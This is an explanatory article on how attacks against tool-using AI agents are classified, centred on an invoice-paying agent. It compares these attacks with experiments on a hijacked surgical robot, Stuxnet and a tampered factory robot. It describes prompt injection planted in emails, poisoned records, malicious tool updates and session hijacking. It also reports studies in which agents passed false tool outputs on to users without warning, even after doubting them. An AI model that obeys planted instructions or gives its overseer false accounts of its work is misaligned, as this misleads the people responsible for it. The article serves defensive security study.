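# Threat taxonomies for attacks on AI agents that act on tool outputs

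## How an agent uses tool outputs, and what a threat taxonomy is for

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it calls software tools, reads their results and chooses its next step. People use agents to search their email, write programs, browse the web and buy things. A tool output is whatever a tool returns to the agent, such as a web page, an email, a file or a database record. The agent acts on these outputs, so anyone who can alter them has some influence over what it does, possibly without breaking into the computer it runs on.

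A threat taxonomy sorts such attacks into classes. Researchers have published many taxonomies but disagree on what to sort by. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (LLM: large language model), reviewed 247 papers and found the work scattered across attack families, layers of defence, fields of application and test settings.

### The agent loop

Suppose the supplier Norland Paper emails a small publishing house an invoice for 4,200 euros, and a manager there asks an agent to check it against the order, pay it and report back. The agent has one tool that reads the company's mailbox, another that looks up orders and suppliers' bank details in the company's records, and a third that makes bank transfers. The manager is the agent's overseer, the human who is responsible for it and may approve, correct or stop it. She reads only the report, which is the agent's account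 of what it found and did, and doesn't open the mailbox or the bank statement.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the cycle that such an agent goes through, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an engineer's account of it for OpenAI's programming agent. For the invoice it runs like this:

1. The agent's software assembles the context, which is the whole text the model reads at a given step. At the start it holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the manager's request.
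2. The model reads the context and produces either a tool call or a closing message. Here it asks for the mailbox tool.
3. The software carries out the call. The model itself only produces text.
4. The tool returns the invoice email, and the software appends it to the context.
5. The model reads the enlarged context and chooses again. It looks up the order, then the supplier's bank details, then requests the transfer. Each result joins the context in turn.
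6. When the model stops asking for tools, it writes the report: the invoice matched the order and Norland Paper has its money.

The prompt grows as the agent works. In Bolin's account, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from the first email is still there when the model composes the bank transfer. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the text grows too long, the software replaces the history with a shorter version, and the model bases later decisions on that version.

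The agent's report is also separate from its work. Bolin notes that a programming agent's main product is often the code it changes on the user's machine, and the closing message signals that it has finished. For the publisher, the product is the transfer. The model writes its report of the transfer from the same context that guided the payment, so if a false bank record misled the agent, the report will coherently repeat the false record.

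### Instructions and data in one text

By the time the agent pays, its context contains the developer's rules, the manager's request, an email from outside and some company records. Only the rules and the request are instructions, but Choi and colleagues note that no enforced boundary separates them from the email and the records.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. They predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from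 all the tokens so far, and they process tokens from the supplier's email in the same way as tokens from the manager. David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, and he calls language models "inherently confusable". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

The telephone network once had the same fault, because it carried control signals on the same channel as voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how callers could whistle those signals into the phone until a new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel.

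Developers label the parts of a context. In Codex, every item has a role, such as developer or user, that indicates how much weight its content should have. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction a level of authority and tells the model to rank conflicting instructions by that level. Training can make a model follow such a ranking most of the time, but does not guarantee it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that role labels, delimiters and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

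Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, through one shared table, so the word "pay" yields the same vector whether the manager or a stranger wrote it. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees a vector and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's error rate cannot fall below

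½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie. It is 0 if they produce the same mix of vectors and 1 if they never produce the same vector. At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses, and only a complete absence of overlap brings the error to zero. From this and two further steps Pant and colleagues prove that no mechanism inside the shared processing can guarantee that a decision such as authorising a tool stays the same when an attacker merely re-encodes the same content.

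The overlap is a fact for single tokens, but the proof only assumes it for the deeper layers of the model, where decisions take shape. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to a separate program that decides whether a tool call may go ahead, such as one that blocks transfers to any account the company has never paid before.

### Where an attacker can stand

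In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that an agent will later read through its tools. This attacker needs less access than any other. Choi and colleagues assume someone who can send an email or post a comment but cannot tamper with the agent, its instructions or the user's request. They also assume that no tool or service is malicious or compromised. In the publisher's case, the attacker could be anyone who knows the company's email address.

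An attack's success can depend heavily on where the text appears. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put up Reddit posts that sent a web agent of the time to a fake shop, where it gave away credit card numbers and addresses in all ten trials. When they sent the agent directly to the shop, the attack failed all ten times.

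An attacker can also control the tool itself. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the updates of one tool that the user has already installed. The update keeps the tool's name, description and normal function, but adds a hidden function that uses whatever permissions the tool already has. The attack plants no instructions in the context, so a filter that inspects the context has none to detect. The attacker in *MalTool* (2026) starts with less access and uploads new malicious tools to a public platform without knowing which agents will select them or for what tasks.

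An intermediary relays messages between two parties and can read, alter or replace them. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) repeats William Stallings's list of what can happen to information in transit: interruption, interception, modification and fabrication. An intermediary between the publisher's agent and its bank could suppress an error message, read the account balance, change the payee's number or make up a confirmation.

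Real attackers do not always keep to one of these places. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), the attacker controls a third-party script, such as an advertising component, that a website loads alongside its own code. The script changes the list of tools that a visiting agent sees, although its author wrote neither the page nor the tool that the agent should have used.

### Perception, intention and action

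An attacker's position does not determine what goes wrong in an attack. It helps to also classify attacks by where events diverge from what the user wanted. This classification is similar to one from experiments on a remotely controlled surgical robot.

A perception attack gives the agent false beliefs about the world while it still pursues the user's task. For example, someone changes Norland Paper's account number in the records, and the agent sends the supplier's payment to a thief. An intention attack makes the agent pursue the attacker's goal. The invoice email might contain text that the model treats as an instruction, leading the agent to send the company's customer list to a stranger. In an action attack, the action executed differs from the one the agent chose. The agent requests the correct transfer, but a tampered payment tool sends the money to a different account.

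An attacker in one position can cause more than one effect. Choi and colleagues divide indirect prompt injection by how the model interprets the planted text. In instruction injection, the model treats the text as an instruction, and the agent drops the user's task for the attacker's. In agent data injection, the model treats the text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, and the agent continues the user's task based on false information. Either attack may require only sending an email, but a defence that keeps data from acting as instructions addresses only instruction injection.

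These categories sometimes overlap. The script that falsifies a list of tools starts as a perception attack, because the agent chooses from a false list. If the chosen tool then does something other than what its description says, the same incident also includes an action attack. All these attacks can end with the same message to the manager, that the invoice has been dealt with.

### What a taxonomy is for

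In 1998 Howard and Longstaff argued that organisations were collecting plenty of information about security incidents but could not combine or compare it because each used its own terms. They wanted classes that do not overlap, cover every case, make clear where each case belongs, give the same result whoever applies them, gain general acceptance and provide some insight. They expected any real taxonomy to fail some of these criteria.

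Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, argued that a taxonomy is "not simply a neutral structure". Its design depends on the question it is meant to answer. Theirs sorted 50 flaws by how, when and where each had entered a system, partly to help people choose defences. For example, an organisation should benefit from spending on code review and testing if most flaws are accidental, but may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers if insiders plant most of them.

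*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) directly connects attacks on agents with defences. It collects 284 attacks from 98 sources and records 660 cases in which a source links a safeguard to an attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings and found strong protection in 32.

A taxonomy also helps to find threats that nobody has examined. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps threats from 66 studies and compares the map with 22 studies that attacked agents in practice and released their materials. The experiments focused on prompts, memory and tools, mostly with a single agent. Attacks that work through the human user or unfold over a long time had received much less attention, at least in that sample.

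Counting attacks may be the hardest use of a taxonomy, because someone must first decide what counts as one attack. Truong-Le and colleagues count the same trick in a web page, an email and a document as one attack if it exploits the same confusion of instructions and data. They count two attacks through the same file separately if one relies on the model following text and the other on a computer running code. Under this rule, attacks on tools and their interfaces form the largest class, with 70 attacks from 21 papers. Prompt injection has fewer attacks, 57, but they come from more papers, 38. Neither the attack counts nor the paper counts measure how often such attacks happen in the world.

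The two coders in that study worked separately at first, and they agreed rather poorly on where one attack ends and the next begins. One listed 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both lists. They agreed fairly well on the kind of attack, choosing the same main class for 79 percent of the 159 shared entries that they could compare. The team later settled the differences against the sources, which produced the final figure of 284.

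Tests need common classes for the same reason. They typically report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim, and two such rates are comparable only if the attacks and aims are alike. *SentryBench* (2026), a test for agents in public-safety work, uses a taxonomy as its grid. The rows are five kinds of attack, and the columns record whether the agent under-reacted, over-reacted or contained the attack. A single rate would have combined missed emergencies with unwarranted searches of people's records. The rows can overlap, however. One is prompt injection, which is a method of attack, and another is privilege escalation, here an excessive search of citizens' records, which a prompt injection could well cause.

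### What to sort by

Such confusions arise when a taxonomy sorts attacks by more than one principle. The most common principle is entry point, a natural choice for someone deciding what to guard. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, groups entry points by stage of the agent's processing, while Li and colleagues distinguish the outside environment, the agent's memory and its external tools.

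An attack can affect a different part of an agent from the one the attacker touched. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and other agents with bodies, illustrates this with planning. If an attacker rewrites the plan directly, planning is the entry surface, but if the plan changes only because a sensor gave a false reading, planning is where the attack spreads or takes effect. Someone who inspects only the altered plan could easily put the defence in the wrong place.

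Taxonomies can define an attack's effect in several ways. *MalTool* sorts what malicious tools do by whether it violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. A taxonomy can also sort effects by whether the agent's perception, intention or action goes wrong. Li and colleagues instead classify by the attacker's aim, separating the theft of private data from harm to the user's computer or to other people. Aims are useful for judging how serious a threat is, though investigators may have to guess at them, especially after a failed attack.

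An attack has all of these features at once, so recent schemes record several of them. Truong-Le and colleagues assign each attack one main class, based on its decisive mechanism, and record its insertion point, target, objective and impact separately. Baek and colleagues use four linked labels: the part affected, the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates and the type of agent it has been tested on. Each label can have several values, which suits attacks that move between components, but the labels do not record the order of events.

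Most of these schemes centre on the machine. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sorts attacks by what they exploit: the interpretation of intent, the evidence a system produces, the authority people have delegated to it, and the understanding of the humans who supervise it. Dykstra accepts that the categories overlap and that one campaign may use them all. The last category covers the publisher's manager, who has the authority to stop a bad payment. An attacker who can shape the report she reads may not need to get past any other control.

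## A surgical robot attacked over a network

In telesurgery, a surgeon works at a console while a robot, possibly in another town, operates on the patient. The console sends her hand movements to the robot as messages, and the robot's side sends back video. Like an AI agent, she sees the operation only through a channel that someone else might control. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) put a hostile computer on the link between console and robot and sorted its possible attacks into three classes. These resemble perception, intention and action attacks on agents, although the names differ.

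The robot was the Raven II, a research machine with two arms. Its console sends about a thousand packets (short messages) per second, each specifying a small change in an arm's position, rotation or grip. The protocol does not resend lost packets, because the next one normally follows a millisecond later. At the time, the robot accepted valid packets from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues attributed to an oversight in development.

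These flaws put no patients at risk. The University of Washington, where the team worked, said that the Raven II was not in clinical use and that hospital robots typically had a secure wired connection to a surgeon in the same room. Remote surgery on patients was still rare then, but it has since become less unusual. Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away* reports that in March 2026 a surgeon in London removed a prostate cancer from a man in Gibraltar, with a delay of about 48 milliseconds and two local surgeons ready to step in.

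### Three classes and two kinds of attacker

Bonaci and colleagues classify attacks by their impact on the surgeon. In intention modification, the attacker changes the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot so that, for example, a gripper opens when she tries to close it. In intention manipulation, her commands arrive intact, but the attacker changes the feedback she receives, such as the video or the forces she feels through the controls. She may then injure the patient by responding correctly to false information. In hijacking, the robot ignores her commands and carries out someone else's.

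The researchers expected altered commands to be fairly easy to notice, since the robot would move oddly. Falsified feedback would be harder to detect, but also harder to produce, because a robot sends so much data. A hijacking could be obvious or discreet, depending on what the attacker made the robot do.

The attacker can take one of two roles. A network observer can only listen to the traffic and then insert false messages, while the surgeon and the robot continue to communicate directly. A network intermediary sits between the surgeon and the robot, so every message passes through the attacker's computer, and the attacker can delay, change or delete messages as well as insert them.

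The attack classes overlap in some cases. An intermediary who replaces all of the surgeon's commands controls the robot as completely as a hijacker does. In the experiments, all the modification attacks came from an intermediary and all the hijackings from an observer, so the results cannot separate the effect of the attack class from the effect of the attacker's role.

Bonaci and colleagues left out attacks on the console or the robot itself, reasoning that hospitals would guard physical access to both. A year later, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied such an attack in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*. They assumed an attacker who had already broken into the Raven II's control computer, perhaps through the hospital's network. Their malicious program changed the motor commands after the robot's software had checked them for safety but before they reached the motors,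 which could make the arms jump several millimetres within a few milliseconds. The surgeon's messages had arrived unaltered and passed every check. An agent's software can have the same weakness if something later in the chain changes a tool call that the software has approved.

### Moving blocks under attack

In the experiments, twenty engineering and computer science students, aged 19 to 28, used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. In the full exercise, the trainee moves six blocks, passing each from one hand to the other in the air, and later moves them back again. The students moved three blocks in one direction and could use either gripper. Bonaci and colleagues defend using students by citing earlier work in which practised non-surgeons did about as well as surgeons on such simple tasks. Several of the results, however,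 come from far fewer than twenty people.

The simplest attacks required no knowledge of what the messages meant. When the attacker shuffled packets, the robot skipped those that arrived out of order and its arms jerked visibly. When the attacker randomly dropped 55 percent of packets one at a time, the robot still worked but grasping became difficult, and at 90 percent it was almost unusable. When the attacker dropped packets in groups of 100, about a tenth of a second's worth, the robot's movements were jerky but it remained generally operable at loss rates up to 20 percent.

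The attacking computer slowed people down a great deal by holding back each command and each feedback message for a random time. Without delay, three participants finished the task in 33 to 65 seconds. With delays between 300 and 700 milliseconds, two of them took more than ten minutes and the third took nearly four. Bonaci and colleagues report an average fivefold increase, though the individual times they print give nearly sevenfold. Times also varied widely between participants. Under one pattern of shorter delays, two took about nine minutes and the third took 87 seconds. Ten people who rated the task's difficulty found it significantly easier without delay, but their ratings did not reliably differ between kinds of delay.

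Surgeons may cope better when a delay is steady. The University of Illinois Chicago reported in 2026 that surgeons could operate skilfully with a total delay of 378 milliseconds, most of which the researchers had added to imitate a satellite link. The delays in the 2015 attack varied from packet to packet, which can also put packets out of order. The Raven II discards out-of-order packets, so packet loss may have caused some of the students' trouble.

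An attacker who understands the message format can also change the commands themselves. Bonaci and colleagues altered the movements and rotations that participants asked for, scaled them at random, reversed the grippers and, in the most drastic version, inverted both arms completely. Participants knew that attacks might occur, but not when or of what kind. Of the five participants whose ratings the paper gives, four noticed the attack. The fifth seems not to have noticed, and rated picking up a block as easier under attack than without one. All five finished the task.

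The robot's operators adjusted to the altered commands within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the arms were fully inverted. Random combinations of the attacks, however, caused dropped blocks, movements outside the permitted workspace and emergency stops. A single altered packet could ruin a grasp. Small changes in position were the least noticeable.

Participants probably recovered quickly because the attacker had not altered the video. They could see that the robot's arm was not following their hands, and could work out by trial and error how it now responded. If the attacker had falsified the video, as some attacks on industrial plants have falsified operators' displays, so that the arm appeared to follow their hands, participants would have had much less to learn from.

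### Takeover and the emergency stop

Each packet to the Raven II carries a sequence number, and the robot acts only on packets numbered higher than the last one it received. This rule protects it from stale commands, but it also let Bonaci and colleagues take control. They read one of the surgeon's packets and sent a new one with a somewhat higher number. The robot accepted it because its software treats any gap of less than about a second as ordinary packet loss. The surgeon's own packets now had numbers that were too low, so the robot discarded them and acted only on the attackers' packets until the numbering wrapped around.

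The attack required only someone who could observe the surgeon's messages, and it did not alter them. Her correct commands reached the robot, which discarded them, so checking that her packets had arrived unchanged would not have revealed the attack. Bonaci and colleagues suggest watching instead for two streams of commands arriving at once or a sudden rise in out-of-order packets.

The same technique also triggered the robot's emergency stop. The robot's software halts the whole system whenever a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. A single forged packet commanding such a movement stopped the robot. Further packets prevented anyone from restarting it properly, so an attacker could make surgery impossible without moving an arm.

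The safety stop that protects patients from accidents thus let the attacker stop the robot at will. The same trade-off could arise with agents. If the publishing house set its agent to halt whenever an email looked suspicious, anyone who knew the company's email address could halt it. That may still be a good rule for payments, where a late transfer usually does less damage than a stolen one, but interrupting surgery is riskier than delaying a payment.

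### The cost and the reach of encryption

Bonaci and colleagues recommend authentication, which lets the robot verify who sent a packet, as the minimum for any remote-controlled robot on a public network. Staff at both ends could agree on a secret by telephone before the operation. To measure how encryption affects processor and memory use, they ran AES, a common encryption method, with three key lengths on an intermediate computer. Processor use did not noticeably increase, and memory use rose by about 3 megabytes.

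They were less hopeful about video because they expected encryption and authentication to slow it too much. Newer equipment has weakened that objection. In *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2025) had surgeons operate on artificial organs over a 30-kilometre link between two Japanese hospitals. Encrypting the connection changed bandwidth use by about 5 megabits per second and added no delay. Devices that inspected the traffic for attacks added at most 2 milliseconds, but they failed to recognise some of the robot's own packets. *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* notes that the country's 2022 telesurgery guidelines already require encrypted private networks. However, good commercial lines offer better conditions than the battlefield radio links that the Raven II's designers had in mind.

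Authentication would have prevented the sequence-number takeover, because the robot could have rejected the forged packet. It would not stop an intermediary from delaying or dropping packets, even ones it could not read or forge. It also would not stop an attacker from flooding the network, as researchers at the University of Washington pointed out. The malicious program in Alemzadeh and colleagues' experiment ran inside the control computer, past the point where any network encryption ends.

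### The class without an experiment

Bonaci and colleagues expected falsified feedback to be harder to detect, but their experiments cover only intention modification and hijacking. The delay tests came closest to testing it, since they delayed feedback as well as commands, but the late video still accurately showed what had happened a moment earlier. They return to falsified feedback only when discussing legal responsibility, where they imagine an attacker who alters the forces a surgeon feels and causes her to harm a patient. They suggest that a lawsuit could depend on whether she should have noticed the alteration.

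Their expectation is still plausible. The students noticed altered commands because the robot's movements on the video didn't match their own hand movements, and falsified feedback can hide that mismatch. Falsified feedback would also get past one defence that the Washington team was developing, a "signature" of the forces and torques typical of a particular surgeon. The signature might expose a hijacker, who moves differently, but a surgeon misled by false video would still match her own signature.

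The later *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (2020) lists this class as a separate failure, "poisoning the feedback loop", and adds that wrong feedback makes it harder to return the robot to its starting position. Such an attack can therefore hamper the recovery as well as cause the injury.

In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) examined whether software could detect attacks that a surgeon might miss. They took recordings from a real Raven II and inserted simulated attacks on the position the robot was told to reach, the force of its motors, and the joint position it reported back. Earlier monitors, including the one by Alemzadeh and colleagues, checked the commands, so they could not detect changes to what the robot reported back. Zhang and colleagues instead compared signals with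 one another, such as the reported motion with the motor force that should have produced it. Each comparison could detect tampering only in the signals it included.

Their detector could pick up a sudden false jump well below the one-millimetre error they took as the clinical limit, but it could miss an error of the same size that built up gradually. The recordings already contained a gradual error that was not an attack: over six hours under load, the reported position of one joint drifted by 0.8 degrees from its true position, probably because a cable stretched. The detector, which looked at about a quarter of a second at a time, missed it. Finding such a drift took a second, slower test that used an external sensor. These results concern monitors on recorded data, and this line of work has not measured how well a surgeon would recognise false feedback.

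### The agent in the surgeon's seat

The three classes apply to AI agents in two ways, depending on who plays the surgeon. In the first, the publisher's agent is the surgeon, its tools are the robot, its tool calls are the commands, and the tool outputs are the feedback. In intention modification, someone changes the account number in the agent's transfer request on its way to the bank. In intention manipulation, someone changes Norland Paper's account number in the company's records, and the agent's request goes through as written. In hijacking, an outsider takes over the agent's connection to the payment tool and sends their own transfers.

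An agent is less able than the students to notice altered commands. The students had continuous video of the pegboard, while an agent usually gets one reply to each call, often from the same tool that went wrong. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines calls that change on the way to execution without any attacker, and separates "loud" cases, in which the result contains an error message, from "silent" ones, in which it does not. A visible jerk of the robot's arm is like a loud case, but a payment tool that pays the wrong account and returns a normal confirmation fails silently, so the agent has no reason to check. Later calls may also use the result of the changed call and lead to a wrong answer even if they run exactly as written.

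Falsified feedback was not tested on surgeons in 2015, but it has since been tested on language models in a large study. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and corrupted the tools' outputs. When the false values were plausible, the agents repeated them in their final answers in 68.0 percent of cases for web search, 40.1 percent for a second model that summarised documents, and 35.5 percent for a tool that ran calculations.

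Trusting a search engine is often sensible, so a model that adopts a false result has not necessarily judged badly. Yang and colleagues therefore also analysed only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. The false result still replaced the right answer in 56.4 percent of cases for search, 26.8 percent for the summaries and 33.5 percent for calculations. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results. Instructing models to verify tool outputs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

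Some agents evidently noticed that something was wrong. They often made more tool calls when the returns were corrupted, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned a value or even stated the correct one. They still gave the user the false value, rarely with a warning. A surgeon who distrusts the video can stop and ask the staff beside the patient, but these agents could mostly only query the same tools again.

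The connections between AI agents and their tools have also been vulnerable to hijacking. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which can use a session identifier to decide where a server sends its responses. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025) records that the identifiers in one implementation were guessable. JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, explains that an outsider with a valid identifier could send requests to the server and have the responses delivered to the legitimate user's session. As with the sequence numbers, the system accepted a predictable value as proof of identity. According to Akamai, the version of the protocol dated 28 July 2026 eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves more of the security to individual developers.

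Encryption protects an agent less than it protects a robot. An authenticated video stream comes from the robot's own camera, which normally shows what is in front of it. An authenticated connection to the publisher's mailbox only guarantees that the messages come from that mailbox, so a message written by a thief will also arrive intact.

### Orders in the feedback

A false picture can make a surgeon who is removing a gallbladder cut in the wrong place, but she will still interpret what she sees with that operation in mind. If text on the screen told her to operate on somebody else, she would presumably call for help. Bonaci and colleagues could therefore assume that an attack on the feedback would not change the surgeon's intentions.

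The assumption fails when a language model replaces the surgeon, because the model may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. Like intention manipulation, such an attack arrives through the feedback, but the commands that follow no longer express what the user wanted. None of the three classes covers an operator that has begun to follow the attacker's instructions.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that had learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements of a surgical robot. The robot removed pieces of foam from a soft model of flesh and stitched an artificial wound. Small changes to the video reduced the success rate by an average of 61 percent across 620 physical trials, while random noise of a similar strength had little effect.

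In some trials the attacker also chose the direction of the robot's error. The most successful method imitated changes in lighting. While the robot was removing foam, this method pushed one wrist joint in the chosen direction by an average of 1.9 to 4.6 percent of its movement at each step, depending on the network. In stitching, the push was below 1 percent. Such pushes can add up because each movement starts where the last one ended. The attackers had access to the networks' internal values, and all the work took place in a laboratory. A human supervisor might not catch such errors immediately, since nine students who watched recordings took an average of 1.8 to 6.3 seconds, depending on the attack, to notice anything wrong.

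The altered images contained no instructions in the ordinary sense. It is hard to say whether they gave the network a false belief or a new goal, because the network turns images into movements without necessarily forming beliefs or goals. But a language model's context contains a request that an observer can read and compare with what the agent does. The distinction between a perception attack and an intention attack is therefore easier to apply to the publisher's agent than to the robot's controller.

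### The human in the surgeon's seat

In the publisher's case, the manager is at the console, and the agent and its tools are the robot. Her request is the command, and the agent's report is the feedback. An outsider commits intention modification by altering the request before the agent receives it, and intention manipulation by altering the report before she reads it. Hijacking occurs when the agent drops her request and serves an attacker.

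The invoice email with a planted instruction therefore changes class depending on who takes the surgeon's role. It is false feedback containing an order if the agent is the surgeon, but a way to take over the robot if the manager is the surgeon and the agent is her robot. The following table shows other attacks that also change class.

| Attack during the invoice task | Agent in the seat, tools as the robot | Manager in the seat, agent and tools as the robot |
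|---|---|---|
| An intermediary changes the account number in the transfer request | Intention modification | Fault inside the robot |
| Someone changes the supplier's account number in the records | Intention manipulation | Fault inside the robot |
| The agent obeys an instruction planted in the invoice email | Arrives like intention manipulation, but changes the agent's goal | Hijacking |
| An outsider takes over the connection to the payment tool | Hijacking | Fault inside the robot |
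| Someone alters the manager's request before the agent receives it | Outside the three classes: the surgeon starts with false orders | Intention modification |
| Someone alters the agent's report before the manager reads it | Outside the three classes: the operation is over | Intention manipulation |

Bonaci and colleagues excluded faults inside the robot from their analysis, while Alemzadeh and colleagues studied them. Such faults are hard to exclude for agents, because what counts as "inside" includes a mailbox that accepts messages from strangers. A hospital can lock the room where the robot stands, but the publisher has to keep its mailbox open to receive invoices.

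The surgeon sees a picture transmitted by a camera, but the manager relies on the agent's report, which will include any false record that misled the agent. Authenticating the message between agent and manager would not help her in that case, because nobody has tampered with it. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested, for example, passed false values on to the user even after questioning those values.

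The right arrangement depends on who is using it. The first suits someone protecting the connections between an agent and its tools, because it shows which message was false. The second suits someone deciding what the manager should see before she approves a payment. Anyone who uses the word "hijacking" in an incident report needs to state whether the agent lost control of its payment tool or the manager lost control of her agent.

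### Two meanings of intention

The names "intention modification" and "intention manipulation" can also mislead, because neither attack changes the surgeon's goal. Intention modification alters the messages that express her intention, and for an agent in the seat it is an action attack. Intention manipulation corresponds to a perception attack. Of the attacks in the table, only the planted instruction gives the agent itself a new goal after it has received a genuine request, and it counts as hijacking when the manager is in the seat.

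Some current work on agents keeps the older usage. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* defines intent as the call the model emits, and deliberately leaves aside what the model or the user was trying to achieve. This makes the question measurable, because researchers can compare the emitted call with the one that ran more directly than they could compare goals.

A defence built on that definition also misses attacks that change what the agent requests. Suppose the publisher installs a program that checks whether every transfer the bank carries out matches what the agent requested. The program would catch an intermediary who changed the account number on the way. But if an instruction in the invoice email had led the agent to request a transfer to the thief, the two records would match and the program would let the payment through.

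## Plants and robots whose operators saw false readings

The surgical-robot experiments of 2015 did not test falsified feedback, but Stuxnet, a program written to sabotage the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had included such an attack since at least 2007. It targeted the plant's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out how the program operated from its code and from photographs and footage of the plant. He found two separate attacks in it, and only the older one replayed recorded readings.

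### Twenty-one seconds in a loop

Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that kept production going when they did. Each group of 164 centrifuges, called a cascade, had valves that cut off any machine that started to vibrate. If the gas pressure then rose too far, another set of valves let the excess out. Operators watched a screen that showed a green dot for each running centrifuge and a grey dot for each one the system had cut off.

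The older attack infected the industrial controllers of this protection system, the small computers that read its sensors and work its valves. The malicious code sat between the controller's normal program and the plant's wiring, and at first it passed every signal through unchanged. When the process reached certain conditions, the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them to the normal program in a loop. That program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The malicious code then shut valves at both ends of the cascade, so gas could flow in but not out. Langner thinks it kept the relief valves closed by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, which made any pressure register as normal.

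This was both a perception attack and an action attack. The normal program received false readings, and the valves did not follow its commands. The false readings did no damage by themselves, but they also went to the control room and the alarm software, which hid the rising pressure from the operators and kept the alarms from triggering.

Langner infers that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually. Their code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before the gas turned solid. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would probably have found the cause, whereas a few extra centrifuge failures would have looked like the usual trouble.

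The second attack, from 2009, sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for a quarter of an hour. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a halt and sped them up again. According to Langner, the attack only suspended the normal program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. He corrects the many accounts that say it also replayed readings. Any screen that displayed the speeds would have shown the last normal values, which looked right because the speed normally never changes. An attacker can therefore deceive an operator without forging anything, if an old reading still looks current.

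Staff in the centrifuge hall could get independent evidence, meaning information that does not pass through the system under attack. Langner points out that they could have heard a whole cascade slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain, and its code is much better evidence of the attackers' intent than of the results. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* used inspectors' reports to examine a possible loss of about six cascades, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Langner cautions that the problems in the 2009 reports could have had another cause, since nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

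### A false display on a factory robot

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) examined a robot arm of the kind that welds and assembles parts in factories, and divided attacks on its controller into five classes. The last column of this table adds a rough equivalent of each class for the publishing house whose agent pays an invoice from Norland Paper.

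| Class | What the attacker changes | Equivalent for the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Settings that determine how closely the arm follows its path | Settings of the payment tool, such as its transfer limit |
| User-perceived robot state alteration | What the operator's display shows | The payment status shown to the manager |
| Robot state alteration | The robot's real mode, without the operator's knowledge | The setting that makes the agent wait for her approval |
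| Production logic tampering | The program for the robot's task | The developer's instructions to the agent |
| Calibration parameters tampering | Corrections that the controller applies to sensor signals | The exchange rate that the agent applies to foreign invoices |

The researchers judged each class of attack against three requirements: the robot should move accurately, avoid damaging itself, and not endanger people nearby. Four of the classes can violate all three. A false display violates only the requirement to keep people safe, because it does not move the arm and causes harm by misleading a person.

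Quarta and colleagues carried out this attack on a caged ABB robot arm, which the operator controls with a handheld unit that has a joystick and a touchscreen. The unit loaded its software from the controller without checking a digital signature, so the researchers could replace the text on the screen. The screen then showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the screen might have approached a robot that an attacker could start at any moment.

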